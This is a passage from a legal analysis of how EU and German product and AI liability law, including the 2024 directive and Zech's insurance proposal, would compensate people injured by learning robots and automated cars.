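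Under the 2024 directive, the manufacturer can no longer argue that the defect arose later, because the defect lies in software that it can still update. The manufacturer keeps the development risk defence, but its success depends on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is that the robot misreads reflections, the defence succeeds because nobody could have discovered the problem. It fails if the defect is that the robot could learn unsafe behaviour without anything to stop it, because engineers knew of that general danger.

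Recital 32 supports the broader description. But if courts always adopted it, the defence would rarely help the manufacturer of a learning system, even though Article 11 makes no exception for such systems. Lawyers can therefore defend either answer until the Court of Justice decides.

Under Zech's proposal, this dispute would not arise. If the legislature had included delivery robots among high-risk systems, the woman would have to prove that the robot broke her leg, and the manufacturer would pay up to the maximum amount.

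A month later, another robot of the same model injures a man in the same way. The first accident has made the danger discoverable. Under the 2024 directive the manufacturer is now liable, because it could still update the robots. Under the 1985 directive it is still not liable, because only knowledge at the time of sale counts. The man might win a claim under German fault-based liability, which requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

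| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive | Zech's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | Harm, defect and causal link | The same, with some help from presumptions | Harm, and that the robot caused it |
| Behaviour learned after sale | Manufacturer can argue that the defect arose later | No such defence while the manufacturer can update the robot | Makes no difference |
| Unforeseeable danger | Defence based on knowledge at the time of sale | Defence based on knowledge up to the end of control | No defence |
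| First accident | Probably no compensation | Uncertain | Compensation up to the maximum |
| Second accident | Probably no compensation | Compensation | Compensation up to the maximum |

### The German law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and Germany's new Product Liability Act takes effect that day. The Bundestag was due to vote on the law on 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed it that week (coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that the courts will have to clarify when a software error gives rise to a claim.

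The government's bill of February 2026 follows the directive closely. Section 2 covers software, section 7 makes learning a factor in judging defects, and section 8 deals with the manufacturer's continuing control. Section 9 keeps the development risk defence, including for AI. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee made a recommendation before the vote, so the final wording may differ from the bill.

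The bill keeps German law's existing exception to the defence for genetic engineering. The federal government argues that genetic engineering may cause harm that nobody could foresee during development, and that victims should still receive compensation. The same reasoning would support an exception for high-risk learning systems, and Germany could have proposed one under Article 18. Such an exception would have brought German law closer to the Juristentag's recommendation and to Zech's position, although victims would still have had to establish a defect.

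Zech does not appear among the experts who advised the Bundestag on the bill. The Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (2026), a collection of written statements for the committee's hearing, includes one by Wendehorst but none by Zech. Wagner also submitted an opinion.

The old law will matter for years, because section 23 of the bill keeps it in force for every product placed on the market or put into service by 8 December 2026. If a robot sold in November 2026 injures someone in 2030, the victim will still have to rely on the rules that Germany adopted in 1989 to transpose the 1985 directive.

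## Proving what caused the harm, and insurance where proof fails

Under the strict liability that Zech proposes, the victim still has to prove what caused the harm, and this becomes harder as machines exchange more data. Zech would first make causation easier to prove. Where proof still fails, he would consider insurance that pays without it.

### A car misled by faulty data

Zech uses connected vehicles as an example. Suppose an automated car receives an incorrect message that the junction ahead is clear, drives on and hits a cyclist. The message came from one of several hundred suppliers whose data a platform combines, and the platform kept no record of which one sent it. The cyclist can identify the car, and through it the manufacturer and the operator, but not the supplier.

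If the law makes the manufacturer or operator strictly liable, the cyclist gets compensation, but Zech is concerned about the effect on the supplier. Suppose the accident cost 50,000 euros and the supplier could have prevented it by spending 5,000 euros on checking its data. The check was worth making, but the supplier has no financial reason to make it because someone else pays for the accident. Holding only the nearest party liable may therefore leave distant parties careless, even if the nearest party did nothing wrong and the distant one breached a duty.

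Contracts reduce the problem, because a carmaker that pays for every accident has a reason to buy data only from suppliers that check it and leave a traceable record. But the carmaker has no contract with a passing car that broadcasts a false position.

Zech cites Spindler's chapter in the first Münster volume when he discusses the danger of misdirected incentives. Spindler was a member of the expert group, so the other experts could have learned of the problem from him.

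### Presumptions and logging

Zech's first remedy is to presume causation for certain high-risk activities. The court would assume that the activity caused the harm unless the defendant proved otherwise. This helps the cyclist against the car's manufacturer or operator, but not against the supplier, because a court cannot apply the presumption to a defendant nobody can identify.

Zech's second remedy is better records. He thinks that duties to disclose and log information can help victims prove their claims, but he doubts that transparency can replace liability, since information about a danger protects people only if they can avoid it. Where disclosure would expose a company's trade secrets, he suggests that limited disclosure to the authorities may be enough. On logging, he cites the expert group's report, so the documented link is his use of the EU text.

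In findings 20 to 23, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed that producers build logging into a technology if the records are typically essential for establishing whether one of its risks caused the harm, and if logging is proportionate. This duty would apply to automated cars, because accidents are frequent and often severe, and the equipment would add little to the price. A talking doll would be exempt because logging would require recording a child's conversations.

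If the defendant has no log or refuses to hand it over, the court should presume whatever the missing information would have proved. In the experts' example, two automated cars exchange signals about which should enter a lane first, and then collide. If one owner refuses to release her car's data, the court presumes that her car signaled the other to go first and then went itself. If the car recorded nothing because its producer had not installed a logging function, the owner has to pay but can recover the money from the producer.

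In the cyclist's case, a log could record the false message and perhaps who sent it. Without a log, the presumption would again apply only against the people responsible for the car. The possible claim against the producer would at least encourage carmakers to record where their data comes from.

### The expert group's other rules on proof

Finding 24 would shift the burden of proof on causation, fault or defect to a defendant who broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. For example, someone might hack a home network in a way typical of poorly secured household devices, and the owner might show that her connected kettle breached a cybersecurity rule. The kettle's producer would then have to prove that the hacker got in through a different device. The experts rejected a presumption in favour of companies that complied with the safety rules, because the technology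 changes faster than the rules.

In other cases, the experts thought victims should still have to prove causation (finding 25), but that courts might lighten this burden after weighing six factors (finding 26), including how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm, how hard it is to reconstruct what happened inside it, and how severe the harm was.

They illustrated this with a retailer's delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. The robot may have been defective, the retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded the robot. A hacker, some teenagers or a falling roof tile may also have caused the accident. If the causes attributable to the retailer are together significantly more likely than the rest, the retailer should have to prove that none of them was responsible, even if no single cause is more likely than not.

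Finding 27 would reverse the burden of proving fault where proving it would be disproportionately difficult or costly for the victim. Finding 28 would apply the same principles to causes on the victim's own side, for instance if her automated car contributed to a collision.

Findings 29 and 30 come closest to Zech's problem of the distant supplier. Companies that cooperate to provide parts of one "commercial and technological unit" should each be liable for the whole amount if the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which part. The experts' example is a smart alarm that fails to alert the police to a burglary. The alarm maker, the smart home system maker and the provider of the underlying platform have detailed contracts about how their products work together, so the homeowner could sue all three. The internet provider would normally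 stay outside the unit, because the alarm works with any connection.

The experts feared that companies might otherwise split a system into separate components to obscure who caused the harm. Like Zech, they worried about incentives, but they proposed a solution within liability law. Their rule would help the cyclist if the carmaker, the platform and the supplier had coordinated their services closely, but it would not cover the passing car with the false position.

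### Articles 3 and 4 of the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission wanted people harmed by AI to have the same level of protection as people harmed by other products. Its proposal for fault-based claims, which it withdrew in 2025, relied on disclosure of evidence and two presumptions.

Under Article 3, someone who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed her would first ask its provider or user for evidence. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing anyone, if she presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure and had to protect trade secrets. If a defendant in a claim for damages disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption.

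Article 4 then dealt with causation. The court would presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if three conditions were met:

1. The claimant had proved a breach of a duty intended to prevent this kind of damage, or the court had presumed one under Article 3.
2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
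3. The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The German dental trade publication ZWP online explains that a breach presumed under Article 3 also satisfied the first condition of Article 4. A company that withheld its records could therefore lose on fault and come closer to losing on causation.

A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could rely on the presumption only for breaches of certain requirements of the AI Act, such as those on training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. For other AI systems, it applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the system would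 have produced the same output without the breach.

If the car's driving software counted as a high-risk system, the cyclist could have asked for its records before deciding whom to sue. If they named the supplier, she could have sued it and, after proving that it had breached a relevant duty, relied on Article 4's presumption that the supplier's bad data had influenced the car's decision. If they did not, she would have had no defendant to use the presumption against. She could still have sued the manufacturer, but would have lost if it had handed over its records and made no mistake.

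Zech responded to the proposal at the second Münster colloquium on 17 November 2022. According to the programme, he spoke on "Causality problems" a few hours after the Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer presented the Commission's plans. Zech's eight-page chapter, "Liability for AI: Complexity problems", appeared in 2023. In it, he starts from the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI and examines the directive's concept of causality. He discusses the causal link between people and the AI separately from the link between the AI's output and the damage, then turns to product liability and ends with suggestions.

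Article 4 made only the first link easier to prove. The second is easy to prove in the cyclist's case, because the car visibly hit her. It would be harder to prove if a patient deteriorated after a doctor followed an AI's advice, because the illness might have worsened anyway.

Other scholars criticised the Commission more openly. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called its approach half-hearted. Both Commission proposals relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions.

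### The proof rules that became law

Articles 9 and 10 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive contain similar tools for claims over defective products, and they are not limited to AI or to high-risk systems. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court again limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant.

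Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the risk of such damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

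Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, she only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes them. Recital 48 gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

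The rules on missing evidence and safety requirements resemble the expert group's findings 22 and 24, but they do not go as far as the Juristentag, which recommended that courts presume a defect whenever an autonomous system has caused harm.

The cyclist would sue the carmaker. If the car drove straight into her in good visibility, she could argue that it obviously malfunctioned. Otherwise she could rely on the complexity of its software, but would have to show that a defect was likely. Article 7 requires the court to consider the foreseeable effects of other connected products on the car. A car that acts on an outside message without checking it against its own sensor data may well be defective. The carmaker might answer that no available sensor could have detected the error.

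If the car was defective, Article 13 prevents the carmaker from reducing its liability on the ground that the supplier contributed to the damage. The supplier may also be liable if the carmaker had agreed to connect its service, but someone still has to identify that supplier. Until then, the carmaker pays all the compensation. The directive improves the cyclist's chances of compensation but doesn't solve the problem Zech describes.

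### Accident insurance in place of liability

Zech models his long-term proposal on German workplace insurance. Employers contribute to a public insurer, and an injured employee claims from that insurer and normally cannot sue the employer. Neither the employee nor the insurer has to prove that the employer was at fault.

For accidents involving AI, the legislature would define which dangerous digital systems the insurance covers. The victim would have to prove that the use of such a system was at least an essential condition of the harm. The cyclist would only need to show that an automated car hit her, and could ignore the supplier, the platform and the question of defects. Parties would still dispute which systems the insurance covers and whether one of them caused the harm.

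Everyone would be insured, but only people who know about the risk and can influence it would contribute. Zech's 2020 paper names manufacturers and professional operators as the contributors. In return, the insurance would free them from liability. A public body would run the scheme. Like the workplace insurers, it could issue rules. It could also collect knowledge about accidents and share it with the public.

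The main objection is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when others pay for the consequences. Zech cites Borges for this objection. In a hypothetical example, 100 data suppliers pay equal contributions. One saves 10,000 euros a year by not checking its data, which causes 50,000 euros of additional accident costs. Its share of those costs is only 500 euros, so it still saves 9,500 euros.

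Zech replies that the insurer can restore the incentive in two ways. It can charge more for riskier classes of system and add a surcharge for misconduct. In the example, a surcharge of more than 9,500 euros would make checking the data worthwhile. The insurer can also pay the victim and then reclaim the money from whoever caused the accident by breaching a duty, which is called recourse. German workplace insurers already have such a claim in cases of intent or gross negligence.

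Zech concedes that recourse brings back the problem of proving who caused the accident, but argues that a specialised insurer can face a technology company in court on more equal terms than an injured individual can. This is convincing where the evidence is hard to understand, but even an expert insurer cannot trace a message that nobody recorded. Surcharges are more promising in such cases, because an inspector can discover that a supplier skips its checks and does not have to link this failure to a particular accident.

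They work only if the supplier belongs to the scheme. A company that sells data but neither makes nor operates the systems would fall outside the two groups Zech named in 2020. In his more flexible 2021 article, he would choose contributors by their general control over the risk, and these could include data suppliers.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

In Finding 33 of its report, the expert group considered compulsory liability insurance more suitable the more frequent or severe the potential harm is, and the less likely the operator is to be able to pay. In Finding 34, it added that compensation funds may protect victims with valid claims that nobody can pay. EU countries already have such funds for people injured by uninsured or unidentified cars.

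| | Compulsory liability insurance | Fund under finding 34 | Zech's accident insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim needs | A claim against an insured person | A valid claim that nobody can satisfy | Proof that a covered type of system caused the harm |
| Effect on liability | Liability remains | Liability remains | Contributors are free from liability, apart from recourse |
| Cyclist's position if neither the manufacturer nor the operator is liable | No payment from their insurers | Payment only if she has a valid claim against the supplier | Payment |

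Zech acknowledges that compulsory insurance combined with strict liability would spread losses much as his scheme would, but the difference matters when victims cannot prove a claim. He had discussed an insurance solution in 2016, but so had other contributors to the same book, and Borges analysed compensation funds in the first Münster volume. The experts could therefore have taken the idea from a member of their own group, and their two findings left liability in place.

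Parliament's 2020 draft required frontend operators of high-risk systems to insure against liability up to the maximum amounts, and backend operators to hold adequate business or product liability cover. In the accompanying resolution, Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation mechanism. A recital encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as mass accidents where compensation would far exceed the maximum amounts, or harm from a dangerous system not yet on the high-risk list.

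The Commission's 2022 proposals contained no compensation fund and no duty to insure. The proposed AI Liability Directive left the question of whether insurance was needed to a later review. In the second Münster volume, the insurance law scholar Helmut Heiss wrote that the Commission had avoided the issue of compulsory insurance in its product liability proposal. Insurance Europe, the industry's European federation, asked for contractual freedom in its *Key messages on the EC proposal on AILD*, so that insurers could study the risks of each technology and decide how to cover them.

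The final Product Liability Directive went slightly further than the proposal. Under Article 8(5), member states may use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for victims of defective products if no one can be held liable, or if the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. The money should preferably not come from public revenue. A state could use this option to help people in the cyclist's position, but only if a defective product caused the injury.
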